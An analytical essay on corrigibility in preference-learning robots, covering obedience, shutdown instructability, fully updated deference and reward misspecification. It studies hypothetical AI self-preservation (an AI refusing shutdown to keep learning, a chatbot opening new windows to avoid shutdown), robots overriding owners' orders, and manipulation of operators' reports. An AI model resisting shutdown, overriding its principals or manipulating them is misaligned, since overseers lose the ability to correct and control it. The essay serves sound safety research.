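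Ordinary noise was one of the seven. Chan and colleagues prove that, for some choices between two actions, a robot can learn everything about the reward from noisy behaviour but nothing from rational behaviour. Suppose the robot knows that A is better than B for the human, but not whether the difference is 1, 2 or 4 units. A rational human always orders A. A noisily rational human with a $\beta$ of 1.44 orders B in 33%, 20% or 6% of rounds respectively, so the robot can infer the size of the difference from her error rate. The proof assumes that the robot knows these rates exactly, and in practice the robot would need many orders to tell 20% from 33%.

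An irrational human is still no better off than a rational one. The most a robot can gain by overriding a rational human is zero, so learning more wouldn't help a robot that already obeys her. The finding matters when comparing people who make mistakes. In the two-option example, the robot only has to learn which action is better, and extra noise can only make that harder. With ten weights, it also has to learn how strongly the human prefers one thing to another. Some noise can help with that, so learning doesn't necessarily get steadily slower as the human gets more careless. All of this requires the robot to know what kind of mistakes the human makes.

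### What simulated humans can't settle

The simulations support the general shape of the curve. The advantage starts near zero, rises as the robot learns and levels off at the amount by which the human falls short of the best action. For noisier humans in this model, it rises more slowly and ends higher. The size of the advantage depends on the experiment's design. With two actions instead of ten, the best action would have been worth about 1.7 instead of 4.7. The $\beta$ of 2 was chosen for the experiment, not estimated from how often people err, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't truly noisily rational.

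The autonomy advantage is hard to calculate for real people because an experimenter has to know how much each action was worth to the person, and nobody can observe a person's reward parameters. Chan and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for using simulated humans. An experimenter could ask people what they value or infer it from what they do, but both methods require an assumption about how people err. If that assumption is wrong, the experimenter may count a good order as a mistake and credit the robot with a gain for overriding it.

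## What control does the human give up?

Theorem 2 has a second half. As the robot's estimate of the reward parameters converges on the truth, its autonomy advantage rises to the ceiling, while its obedience approaches the probability that the human's order is a best action. Milli and colleagues call this probability $Q_n$ and show that

$$O_n - Q_n \to 0$$

A robot that knows $\theta$ takes a best action in every round, and it breaks ties in favor of the human's order. Its action therefore matches the order exactly when the order is a best action.

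In the two-option example, obedience is 84% in round 3, 81.4% in round 5 and 80% in the limit. (It is slightly higher in even-numbered rounds because the robot obeys when the orders tie.) For a human who errs in 40% of rounds, the limit is 60%, so the people with the most to gain from overrides end up with the least obedient robots.

In the limit, no single order from the owner affects what the robot does. The robot takes the action it has identified as best, whatever she says. If it is 80% obedient, that means she happens to order that action 80% of the time, not that she is in control 80% of the time.

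### How often the order makes a difference

The human controls a round if the robot would have acted differently had she given the other order. She always controls round 1. In round 3, her order matters only if the first two orders differ, which happens in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. If the first two agree, the robot follows them regardless of the third.

In any odd-numbered round, the order makes a difference only if the earlier orders split evenly. With an error rate of $e$, the probability of this is

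$$\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\,[e(1-e)]^{(n-1)/2}$$

For a human who errs in 20% of rounds, the figures are:

| Round | Obedience | Cases where her order makes a difference | Wrong orders that the robot follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 84% | 32% | 36% |
| 5 | 81.4% | 15.4% | 18.1% |
| 7 | 80.6% | 8.2% | 9.9% |
| 15 | 80.0% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| limit | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Obedience barely changes after round 5, but the human's control over the current round keeps falling towards zero. By round 7, the robot has reached about five sixths of the maximum gain, and her order makes a difference in only one case in twelve.

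The human still has some influence, because the robot learned what to do from her orders. But the robot now acts on the whole record of those orders, and each new one is a smaller part of it. That is fine if she wants the robot to do what she has generally wanted, but it's a problem if she needs it to follow a particular order.

### Obedience as a test of what would happen

Carey and Everitt define obedience by what the system would do if a person asked it to shut down. Their running example is a future chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people in conversation. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user. She then decides whether to end the conversation, and the chatbot decides whether to shut down or carry on, perhaps by opening a new chat window.

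Write $H = 0$ for a request to shut down and $S = 0$ for an actual shutdown. Obedience then means

$$P(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1$$

The "do" stands for an intervention that sets her request to "shut down", whatever she would otherwise have said. The two-option robot would fail such a test, because if an experimenter switched its owner's order to the wrong action, the robot would follow it in only 36% of cases in round 3, and in none in the limit. A shutdown test does not fit a choice between A and B exactly, but applying it here shows what Milli and colleagues' measure does not capture.

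Obedience is no use if the human doesn't ask when she should, or if shutting the system down would itself do harm. Carey and Everitt therefore add two conditions:

- The human is *vigilant* if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, shutting the system down would be better for her than letting it continue. She may also request it when she doesn't need to. The system has to ensure that she is vigilant, so it can't use threats, lies or silence to keep her from asking.
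- The system is *cautious* if shutting it down would leave her no worse off than a neutral level of utility, which they set at zero. Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

A system that is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious is *shutdown instructable*. Its expected value to the human can't be negative. She asks for shutdown whenever it would be better for her, and the system obeys. If she doesn't ask, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. She therefore does at least as well overall as if the system had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero.

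The human in Milli and colleagues' model isn't vigilant. Suppose B means "stop" and stopping is right for her. In 20% of rounds she orders A anyway, and a perfectly obedient robot carries on. Carey and Everitt's guarantee doesn't cover her, because it assumes the human never makes such mistakes. Correcting them is one of the ways an overriding robot outperforms an obedient one. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance with certainty is a strict requirement and that existing methods will probably fall short of it in some cases. They suggest that AI advisers could debate a plan in front of her, or that the system could explain its plan's consequences, but these measures could only reduce her mistakes, not eliminate them.

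### Doing the right thing without being asked

A system can also shut down at the right times because it knows what the human wants. Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever that would be better for her, given the information she has, whether or not she asks. Every shutdown instructable system is shutdown aligned, but the reverse isn't true.

Their counterexample is a chatbot that first manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It can still work out her real wishes and shut down when it should, so it counts as shutdown aligned. But if her values change so that all she wants is for the chatbot to obey her, her expected utility drops to -1, whereas shutting it down would have given her 0. A chatbot that neither manipulates nor disobeys passes both tests.

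In the limit, the two-option robot resembles this chatbot in one respect, though it doesn't manipulate anyone. It does the right thing because of what it has learned about the human, regardless of her current order.

Carey and Everitt's simple test of whether a person is in control is whether the system would still obey if she changed her mind. They build on a proposal by Alexander Turner, who calls a system *non-obstructive* if switching it on doesn't hinder her in pursuing any goal she might come to have. In their version, her values and her behaviour both change, and the system passes if it still does at least as well for her as shutting down would. They allow only changes that leave her vigilant in every situation where she was vigilant before.

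Theorem 14 states that a system is non-obstructive under all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The argument that these two conditions are sufficient is much the same as before. A change in her values doesn't alter how the system responds to a request, so it still obeys, and she is still vigilant by assumption. Whenever the system would now do worse than shutdown, she asks it to stop and it does.

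For the other direction, suppose the system would ignore the human's request to shut down in one situation. Carey and Everitt imagine changing the setup so that she makes the request in that situation and loses some amount $\alpha$ when the system ignores it. They can make $\alpha$ large enough that she would have been better off with shutdown, however unlikely the situation is. A similar argument applies to a system that lets her vigilance lapse.

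The equivalence doesn't include caution, so a non-obstructive system may still make itself indispensable. The theorem also covers only changes that preserve vigilance. If the human used to want the chatbot running at all times, she counted as vigilant without ever checking on it. If she then changes her mind and still doesn't check, the theorem gives her no guarantee.

This result is consistent with Milli and colleagues' because the two theorems cover different risks. Theorem 1 averages over the values she might have, weighted by a correct prior, with a limit on the loss from any mistake. Theorem 14 covers every change that preserves vigilance, including very improbable ones, with no limit on the loss. A preference-learning robot seems reasonable for a task such as choosing a route, where a bad override wastes a few minutes. Theorem 14 is the better guide for a system in charge of an electricity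 network, where ignoring one request could do more harm than years of good overrides would make up for.

Guaranteed obedience also lowers performance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical methods for getting agents to accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance. In the two-option example, a robot that follows every order loses 0.4 units per round in the long run. A robot that guaranteed obedience only for shutdown would lose less.

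### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Carey and Everitt also show that a shutdown-aligned system must follow a human's requests if it doesn't shut down indiscriminately, its own action determines whether it shuts down, it is cautious, and it remains uncertain about her values. Specifically, it must assign some probability to her needing it to shut down whenever she requests shutdown or might have failed to request it when she should. It can then be sure of shutting down at the right times only by keeping her vigilant and doing as she asks.

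Such a system therefore listens to the human because it is uncertain, and it loses that uncertainty as it learns. A robot that defers because the human knows something it doesn't will stop deferring once it has learned all it can from her. MIRI calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

In the off-switch example with a human who makes the wrong call one time in five, the robot stops waiting for her once it is more than 80% sure that its action is good. In the two-option example, the robot can pass that level after only two orders. If they agree, it is 94% sure, and it will override the third order if it differs.

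The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with a deliberately absurd example. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, founded by Stuart Russell, one of Milli's co-authors.) A very capable AI thinks that humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers the three equally likely. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch.

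The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples. If it can only guess between them, it may do better to let the programmer switch it off, since people will then pursue what they really want. But it can also refuse to be switched off, find out which one people prefer, and make that. By its own estimate this is the best choice, yet it is a disaster because people wanted neither.

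The robot in Milli and colleagues' repeated game can ignore an order, which is the milder form of this problem, but it has no reason to prevent one, because its actions don't affect later rounds. If its actions did have later effects, the robot could have an incentive to resist before it had finished learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI points out in the same post that an AI can foresee that it will eventually have gathered all the useful evidence, and can protect itself now so that it will still be there to act on that evidence.

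The usual reply is that a fully updated robot with the right answer needs no correction. Once the two-option robot knows which action its owner values, it earns 1 per round, compared with 0.6 if it followed her orders. Making it defer again would only bring back her mistakes. Russell goes further and argues that the learned values needn't be perfect. If maximising them gave people at least 99.9% of what they could have had, that would still be "probably way better than their own unaided efforts". He says the AI in the paperclip story could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every other possibility.

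Yudkowsky replies that this is roughly what will happen. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to state will settle on values far from the true ones, and that the AI will then have no reason to let anyone change the rule. According to the post, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence can correct.

The disagreement also depends on how much harm a small error does. Russell's 99.9% describes the result for people, so he assumes that a slightly wrong model produces a slightly worse outcome. In the repeated game, the possible loss grows with the range of options. When the weight the car gave to skid risk was off by 0.1, its owner lost at most 0.2 because the options differed by only 2 points of risk. With the same error, she could lose 200 if the robot could choose between actions that differ by 2,000 points. Russell's reply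 is therefore convincing for a robot with a short list of ordinary actions, but less convincing for a very powerful system, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

A robot's uncertainty about its goal is not enough to ensure that it defers to a human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the argument for deference weakens unless the robot's uncertainty is calibrated and it sees the human's interventions as sufficiently rational. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

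Thorstad's discussion of conditional preferences suggests another reason for an agent to listen. His dog picks up something on a walk and would prefer to eat it, but drops it when he asks. An agent might likewise prefer to carry on, but prefer to stop if asked. If the agent cares about what people want, the request could be a credible sign that they want it to stop.

How much this helps depends on how much else the robot knows. In the two-option example, an order against the robot's current view always divides the odds it gives that view by 4. After 49 rounds, A is typically ahead by 29 orders, so the odds for A are about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1. One order for B lowers them to about 7 × 10¹⁶ to 1, and the robot still takes action A. A request treated only as evidence would not stop such a robot, which is the reason for giving shutdown its own rule.

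### If she changes her mind

The reward parameters are fixed in Milli and colleagues' model, but people's preferences change over time. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites work by Carroll and colleagues on such changes. The two-option example shows what happens when a robot assumes that preferences stay fixed.

Suppose the owner wants A for 49 rounds and then wants B. She still errs in 20% of rounds, so she now orders B 80% of the time. The robot treats her preference as fixed, so it interprets the new orders as a run of mistakes and keeps taking action A. On average, A's lead is 0.6 × 49 = 29.4 orders when she changes her mind, and it shrinks by 0.6 per round after that. The robot therefore takes about another 49 rounds to switch to B.

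During that time it earns -1 per round, while an obedient robot would earn 0.6. She loses 1.6 units per round relative to obedience, or about 78 in total. Before the change, she could have gained at most 0.4 per round, and she gained about 18 over the first 49 rounds. The robot then outperforms an obedient one again, but it doesn't make up the loss until about round 250.

Relearning takes about as many rounds as she held the earlier preference. If she changes her mind after 1,000 rounds, relearning takes about 1,000 more, so the robot with the best record adapts most slowly. If she changed her mind every 49 rounds, the robot would be right about half the time and earn close to zero on average.

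Her orders had stopped having much effect on the robot long before the change, but the obedience score didn't reflect this until she wanted something else. Just before the change, the robot matched about 80% of her orders. Just after it, the same robot following the same rule matched about 20%, because it now agreed with her only when she ordered A by mistake. This is a small example of the changes of mind that Theorem 14 is about.

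A better model would reduce the loss considerably. If the robot allows for a 1% chance in each round that her preference has flipped, its odds before a new order level off at about 74 to 1, however long the record. Three orders in a row for the other action would then change what it does, compared with 29 for the robot that assumes a fixed preference. It occasionally mistakes a run of errors for a change of mind, but three errors in a row have a probability of only 0.008, so it loses little. It needs a reasonable estimate of how often people change their minds, and after a real change it will still override the first two orders for the new action.

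### If being overridden is a cost in itself

Even if her preferences never change and the robot is usually right, she may mind that it didn't do as she said, which the shared reward leaves out. Suppose that each override costs her $c$ units, whether or not it corrects a mistake. The advantage then becomes

$$\Delta_n - c\,(1 - O_n)$$

In round 3 of the two-option example, the robot gains 0.192 on average by overriding the human in 16% of cases. Let $c$ be how much she minds each override, in the same units. Overriding is worthwhile only if $0.16c$ is less than 0.192, so $c$ has to be below 1.2. The right action is worth 2 units more than the wrong one, so obedience is the better policy only if she minds an override more than 60% as much as a wrong action.

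The threshold rises as the robot learns, because fewer of its overrides are mistaken. It is about 1.53 in round 5 and approaches 2 in later rounds. Above 2, the human prefers a wrong action that she ordered to a right one against her orders, so even a robot with perfect knowledge should obey. With a human who errs in 40% of rounds, the threshold in round 3 is 0.4, because two in five of the robot's overrides replace a correct order with a wrong action. Early on, the robot has the weakest case for overriding this human, even though she makes the most mistakes.

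A robot that knows $c$ can choose when to override. If it believes with probability $p$ that its own choice is right, an override gains $2(2p - 1)$ on average, and it should override only if that gain is more than $c$. When $c$ is 1.5, it needs to be more than 87.5% sure. In round 3 it is never more than 80% sure when it disagrees with an order, so it obeys. In round 5 it overrides the human only if all four earlier orders were for the other action.

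Adding $c$ to the reward restores the guarantee of Theorem 1, since the robot can always avoid $c$ by obeying. But the robot can't learn $c$ from the human's orders. In Milli and colleagues' model she gives the same orders whether or not the robot follows them, so they contain no information about how much she minds being disobeyed. She would have to tell the robot some other way, or its designers would have to guess $c$.

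## Does the way the robot learns make it more obedient, and what if it misjudges the human's errors?

All preference-learning robots whose estimates converge end up with the same autonomy advantage, so the estimation method matters mainly in the early rounds. Milli and colleagues compare the Bayesian and maximum-likelihood robots with a third, the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) robot. It has the same prior as the Bayesian robot and sees the same orders, but it acts on the single most probable $\theta$ instead of the average.

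The Bayesian robot is the best of these if its model is right, but averaging over all possible weights can take a great deal of computation in complex environments. Maximum likelihood takes less, and with the noise parameter $\beta$ set to 1, it is equivalent to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, say that practitioners prefer maximum likelihood to the Bayesian method because it handles high-dimensional problems better.

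### Orders that look wrong whatever she wants

Some orders make every preference-learning robot disobey. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, with feature values (-1, -1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the actions are three speeds for a car, and the features are time saved and noise. An owner who likes saving time more than she minds noise should want the fastest speed, and an owner with the opposite priorities should want the slowest. No weights make the middle speed the best, so an order for it is *dominated*. By Lemma 1, a preference-learning robot never follows a dominated order, because it only takes actions that are best under some estimate of $\theta$.

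The lemma holds only if "best" means strictly better than everything else. If the weights cancel out, as 1 and -1 do, all three speeds are worth the same. Such weights also maximise the probability of a single order for the middle speed, at one third, so a maximum-likelihood robot that breaks ties in favour of the order would obey after all.

Dominated orders become more common when there are many actions and few features. In the 2017 simulations, with ten actions and ten randomly drawn features, no order was dominated for a robot that used all ten features. The actions were ten random points in ten dimensions, so each was a corner of the shape they span and therefore the best action for some set of weights.

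### The first order

By Theorem 4, the maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order it receives if that order is undominated and the designer puts a suitable bound on the size of the weights. Without the bound, the robot would have no estimate after one order. If some weights make the order the best action, doubling them keeps it the best and also makes the order more probable, because the noise formula makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. The probability keeps rising towards 1 as the weights grow but never reaches it, so no weights maximize it.

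If the order is not dominated and the bound is large enough, some of the allowed weights give the order a probability above one half. The maximum-likelihood estimate gives it at least as high a probability, so the order is more probable than any other action and is therefore the best action under the estimate. Since no preference-learning robot follows a dominated order, the maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order whenever any of them would. The required bound depends on the options. If two actions are almost identical, only very large weights make one clearly more probable than the other.

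The Bayesian and MAP robots have no such guarantee, because a strong prior can outweigh the order. When 90% of owners in the two-option example want A, the Bayesian robot overrides a first order for B, because 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 is greater than 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The maximum-likelihood robot compares only 0.2 with 0.8, so it obeys. Overriding gains 0.2 on average if the prior is right but loses 0.6 if owners are evenly split. If those are the only two possibilities, a designer should prefer the Bayesian robot in this round only if she is more than 75% sure that the prior is right.

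The difference between the robots shrinks quickly:

| Round | Maximum-likelihood robot | Bayesian robot, 90% of owners want A | Bayesian robot, owners evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | -0.600 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.288 | -0.096 |
| 5 | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.131 |

By round 5, the Bayesian robot does better than an obedient one even when its prior is wrong. Maximum likelihood mostly protects the human from poor performance in the early rounds, which matters more when the robot will take only a few orders from her.

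Milli and colleagues also state, without giving an example for lack of space, that the MAP robot may disobey a first order that the Bayesian robot would follow. Suppose, for example, that 90% of owners mildly prefer A, as before, while the other 10% strongly prefer B, which earns them +5 where A earns -5. An owner with such a strong preference almost never errs, so after an order for B the weights are 0.18 for the mild owner and 0.10 for the strong one. The MAP robot concludes that it has a mild owner and takes action A. The Bayesian robot averages the rewards over both types of owner, which gives A an expected reward of about -1.1, so it obeys. Of the three methods, MAP looks like the least attractive here, since it relies on the prior but ignores how much reward a mistake would lose.

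Theorem 4 applies only to the first order. It therefore supports little more than Milli and colleagues' description of the maximum-likelihood robot as giving people the "benefit of the doubt" at the beginning.

### When the robot has the error rate wrong

So far the robot has known that the human errs in 20% of rounds. Suppose it thinks she errs in only 5%. After a first order for B, the Bayesian robot with the 90% prior on A compares 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for A with 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for B, so it now obeys. It overrides the order only if it thinks her error rate is above 10%, which is the prior probability that she wants B.

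In this example, overestimating how often the human errs makes her worse off than an obedient robot would, while underestimating it only misses a possible gain. If she errs in 20% of rounds and the robot estimates 5%, it obeys and misses the gain of 0.2. If she errs in 5% and the robot estimates 20%, it overrides her correctly in 4.5% of first rounds and wrongly in 9.5%, which loses 0.1 on average.

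The maximum-likelihood robot obeys at either rate. This is an instance of Theorem 5, which states that a wrong noise level never changes the maximum-likelihood robot's action but can change the Bayesian robot's. The proof relies on the fact that, in the repeated game, the noise formula contains the weights and the noise parameter only as the ratio $\theta/\beta$. If the robot assumes a $\beta$ twice as large as the true one, weights twice as large fit the orders exactly as well as before:

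$$\hat{\theta}' = \frac{\beta'}{\beta^0}\,\hat{\theta}$$

Here $\beta^0$ is the true noise parameter and $\beta'$ is the one the robot assumes. Doubling every weight doubles the value of every action, so the best action stays the best. The robot misjudges how strong her preferences are but still chooses the same action.

The Bayesian robot can't rescale its estimate so freely because its prior is about $\theta$ itself. Her orders outweigh the prior at once if the robot thinks they are nearly perfect, but the prior decides if it thinks they are nearly random. With the 90% prior, a robot that assumes a 20% error rate chooses B once there are two more orders for B than for A, while one that assumes 40% needs six more. If the owner wants B and really errs in 20% of rounds, orders for B lead by two after about 3 rounds on average and by six after 10, so assuming the wrong error rate delays the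 robot's learning but doesn't stop it.

Milli and colleagues suggest that Theorem 5 may explain why maximum entropy methods work well in practice even though they fix $\beta$ at 1. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later proved a version of the theorem for problems in which actions have lasting effects. If a human is noisily rational, a learner that assumes the wrong noise level still ranks all possible policies correctly once it has enough data.

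*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the rescaled weights must stay within whatever bound the learner uses. Theorem 4 needs such a bound. As long as some set of weights makes every order so far the best one, the likelihood keeps rising as those weights are scaled up, so the estimate ends up at the bound. Changing $\beta$ then has the same effect as moving the bound, which can change which action looks best in the next round. Strictly, Theorem 5 applies only after the human has made enough mistakes that no set of weights makes all her orders the best ones.

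It also requires the same noise level in every round. Suppose the owner in the two-option example errs in 5% of rounds when she is paying attention and in 40% when she isn't. She orders A once while attentive and B twice while distracted. The odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of A, but a robot that assumes a single error rate follows the majority and picks B.

The same assumption is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a learner fits a reward to people's choices between pairs of outputs from an AI model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes to vary the rationality parameter between comparisons, giving less weight to those that a bias has probably distorted. This can help only if the designer can identify those comparisons.

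### Errors of the wrong kind

Theorem 5 covers a robot that misjudges how often the human errs, as long as her errors are noisily rational. Real people also make systematic mistakes. Hong and colleagues mention examples from cognitive science in which people underestimate the effect of inertia on a moving object and overestimate their control over chance events.

An owner who underestimates inertia often gives the car bad orders in the snow. Keeping up speed saves 4 minutes and adds 2 points of risk. With weights of 1 on minutes and -5 on risk, it is worth 4 - 5 × 2 = -6 to her. If she perceives only a quarter of the added risk, or 0.5 points, it seems worth 4 - 5 × 0.5 = 1.5. With a $\beta$ of 1.44, she then orders the car to keep going 74% of the time and to slow down 26% of the time.

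The car's model has the real risk and the right $\beta$. The only estimate of her weight on skid risk that fits her orders is -1.25, since 4 - 1.25 × 2 is also 1.5. The car therefore keeps going every time and overrides exactly the orders that were good for her. An obedient car would earn about -4.4 per round, while this one earns -6, so the autonomy advantage is about -1.6. More data won't correct the estimate, because her orders look exactly like those of someone who sees the risk correctly and minds it less.

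Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a robot cannot learn both a person's mistakes and her values from a single set of data by looking for the simplest joint explanation, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. In the snow example, the car would therefore have to know from some other source that drivers underestimate skidding.

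Many other departures from noisy rationality do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that a learner that assumes noisy rationality still finds the best policy if, in every situation, the human's most probable action is the best one. Otherwise, it loses this guarantee. They also assume that the human takes every action at least occasionally, but think most sensible algorithms could work without this assumption. In the two-option example, it makes no difference why she errs in 20% of rounds, because over enough rounds most of her orders will be right. The owner in the snow doesn't meet the condition, because she gives the best order only 26% of the time.

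The result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to reproduce any behaviour it observes. A model with ten weights may not be flexible enough. The result also guarantees only that the robot will identify the best action, not that it will rank the others correctly. Suppose an owner picks her best route 60% of the time, her second-best 15% and her third-best 25%, perhaps because the third-best is familiar. A robot that assumes she picks better routes more often will rank the third-best route above the second-best. This error matters only when the best route is closed. Skalse and Abate show that the full ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the robot's sole mistake is about the noise level.

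Assuming the human is perfectly rational is much worse. Skalse and Abate found that this model tolerates no errors in its assumptions. In the two-option example, it fails after one order for A and one for B, because no value of $\theta$ makes both orders right.

The human may also be unsure what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still working them out. One of its models assumes that she chooses noisily according to her current estimate of the reward, and that the total error in this estimate over $T$ rounds grows more slowly than $T$, so her average error shrinks towards zero. This violates Milli and colleagues' assumption that she knows $\theta$ from the start, but the effect is temporary. If the owner in the two-option example mistakenly prefers B for her first ten rounds, B will be about six orders ahead,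 and she will need about ten more rounds of preferring A to cancel that lead. Until then, a maximum-likelihood robot will mostly take the wrong action, often overriding her correct orders.

### Is a nearly right model good enough?

No model of human error will be perfect, so designers need to know whether a small mistake in the model leads to only a small mistake about the human's values. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a small mistake about how she discounts the future, or about how the world responds to actions, can lead to a large mistake about her values. In 2022, they had presumed that it would lead to only a small one.

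They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if both rank all policies the same way, to 1, if the rankings are opposite. If the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance can be 0.5 or more, which they describe as very large. For example, a reward might give 900 for arriving somewhere and subtract 1,000 for leaving one step later. To someone with a discount factor of 0.90, the penalty is worth 900 on arrival, so the two cancel and neither affects her behaviour. With a factor of 0.91, the penalty is worth 910 and each visit loses 10 units, which could easily outweigh the differences she cares about. People's discount factors are hard to determine, and published estimates vary widely.

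This is a worst case that depends on rewards with huge amounts that happen to cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer could avoid the problem by ruling out such rewards, although she would have to be sure not to rule out the true one. The result about discounting also doesn't apply to problems in which actions don't affect what happens next, such as Milli and colleagues' repeated game, so the danger appears only in the full supervision POMDP.

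Another of Skalse and Abate's results does apply when each round stands alone. However small the difference between the owner's behaviour and the robot's model of it, the inferred reward can be almost as wrong as possible. This can happen, for example, when the owner hardly cares which option she gets. An owner who prefers A to B by 0.002 units orders A 50.03% of the time, and one with the opposite preference orders it 49.97% of the time, so a tiny flaw in the model is enough to make the robot mistake one for the other. This is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale, because the scale ignores how strong a preference is, but the owner loses only 0.002 units per round.

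Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they also prove a negative theorem. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a human whose behaviour is as close as you like to the robot's model but whose true reward parameters are very far from the robot's estimate. In their contrived example, the action is a number between 0 and 1, and the human becomes a billion times more likely to choose numbers in a narrow window around the one the robot observed, but only if her reward parameter is below 0.001. They consider this unlikely in practice, because it places the bias exactly where the data happen to be.

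Their positive theorem rules out such cases by assuming *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as the reward for one option rises, an option that has become less popular can't become more popular again. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\|^2\right] \leq \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\tilde{\theta}$ is the robot's estimate and $\theta^*$ is the true value. $D$ measures how much the human's behaviour differs from the robot's model of her (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations she encounters), and $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving $D$ halves the bound on the squared error.

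The assumption has to hold in every situation, and the simulated human in the 2017 experiments doesn't satisfy it. Her choice among ten actions depends on only nine differences between them, which can't determine ten weights. A version that averaged over rounds would presumably be enough, but Hong and colleagues don't prove this.

The bound can also be very loose. They show that $D$ grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, their formula allows $D$ to be as large as 9. $D$ could reach 9 if the human always chose an action that the model gave a probability of about 1 in 8,000.

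Hong and colleagues' experiments are more informative than this bound. In one set, a simulated human crossed a grid towards a goal whose value the robot had to infer. She could stop early at a waypoint worth 1, lava squares could trap her, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated humans underestimated how often moves went astray, and others were short-sighted. In the second set, the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to play. In both sets, the error in the inferred reward rose with the gap between the human and the robot's model of the human, but less than proportionally.

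They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The robot then used models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation in different proportions. The more closely the model resembled the people, the better the robot located the landing pad, and small modelling errors showed no sign of causing large mistakes.

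These results are encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number in each task. Its best model of the real players was the imitation of their play, which a designer could build only after recording people doing the same task. The experiments measured the error in the inferred reward, not how much the human would lose if the robot acted on that reward.

Skalse and Abate object to using the distance between weights as a measure, because an estimate of -0.01 is very close to a true value of +0.01 but would make the robot do the opposite. This objection is weaker in the repeated game, where a small error in the weights can cause only a small loss per round, provided the options don't differ too much. For this model, the distance between weights seems the more useful of the two measures.

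### When the robot's actions affect what comes next

In the repeated game, the value of an action is just its immediate reward. When actions have later effects, a person may value something purely because of where it leads. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a learner that mistakes this kind of value for reward. In its three-state example, state 1 gives no reward, and attempts to leave it succeed only with probability $\epsilon$. State 2 gives a reward of $-1$ per step but leads to state 3, which gives a reward of $M$ and leads back to state 1.

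A sensible person passes through state 2 as fast as she can. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $M$ is 11, she earns about 0.83 per step on average. She rates state 2 highly because the payment comes next. Suppose a learner learns her ratings perfectly, up to a constant, but mistakes them for rewards. It concludes that state 2 is good in itself, so it stays there forever and earns -1 per step.

A robot whose actions have later effects can also influence the human's orders. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an operator wants one of three actions, each equally likely, and tells the robot which one. Her report is accurate unless the robot manipulates her, which shifts the report by one, so she asks for action 1 when she wants action 0. A robot that knows about the shift can correct for it and still do what she wants.

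Carey and Everitt compare two models of the operator, which differ in how manipulation changes her report. (Their text says that the second operator always reports accurately, but the policy they give for her only works if her report shifts the opposite way.) The scores are:

| Robot | Its model of the operator is right | Its model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulates her and corrects for the expected shift | more than 2/3 | -2/3 |
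| Leaves her alone and does as she says | 2/3 | 2/3 |

According to Carey and Everitt, a robot that maximises expected reward will bet on whichever model it considers more probable. This follows only if a successful bet scores at least 2. If it scored 1, manipulating the human would be the better choice only if the robot were more than 80% sure of its model, so the danger is greatest when the robot is confident in a wrong model.

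Obedience does so well in this example because the operator makes no mistakes when the robot leaves her alone. If she made mistakes even then, an obedient robot would lose reward, but its reward would not depend on how its designers had modeled her errors.

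## What happens when the robot's model omits something the human cares about, and can it find out?

A robot can have the right model of how the human errs and still misjudge her values, because it learns weights only for the features it is given. Milli and colleagues tested this by giving their simulated maximum-likelihood robot the wrong number of features. The human valued ten features of each action, as before. The robot saw either only some of them or all ten plus others that did not affect her reward.

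The robot was more obedient with surplus features than with the right ten, and its autonomy advantage stayed positive and converged to the maximum. It was less obedient than it should have been when features were missing, and its advantage could be negative. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

### Why missing features make the robot less obedient

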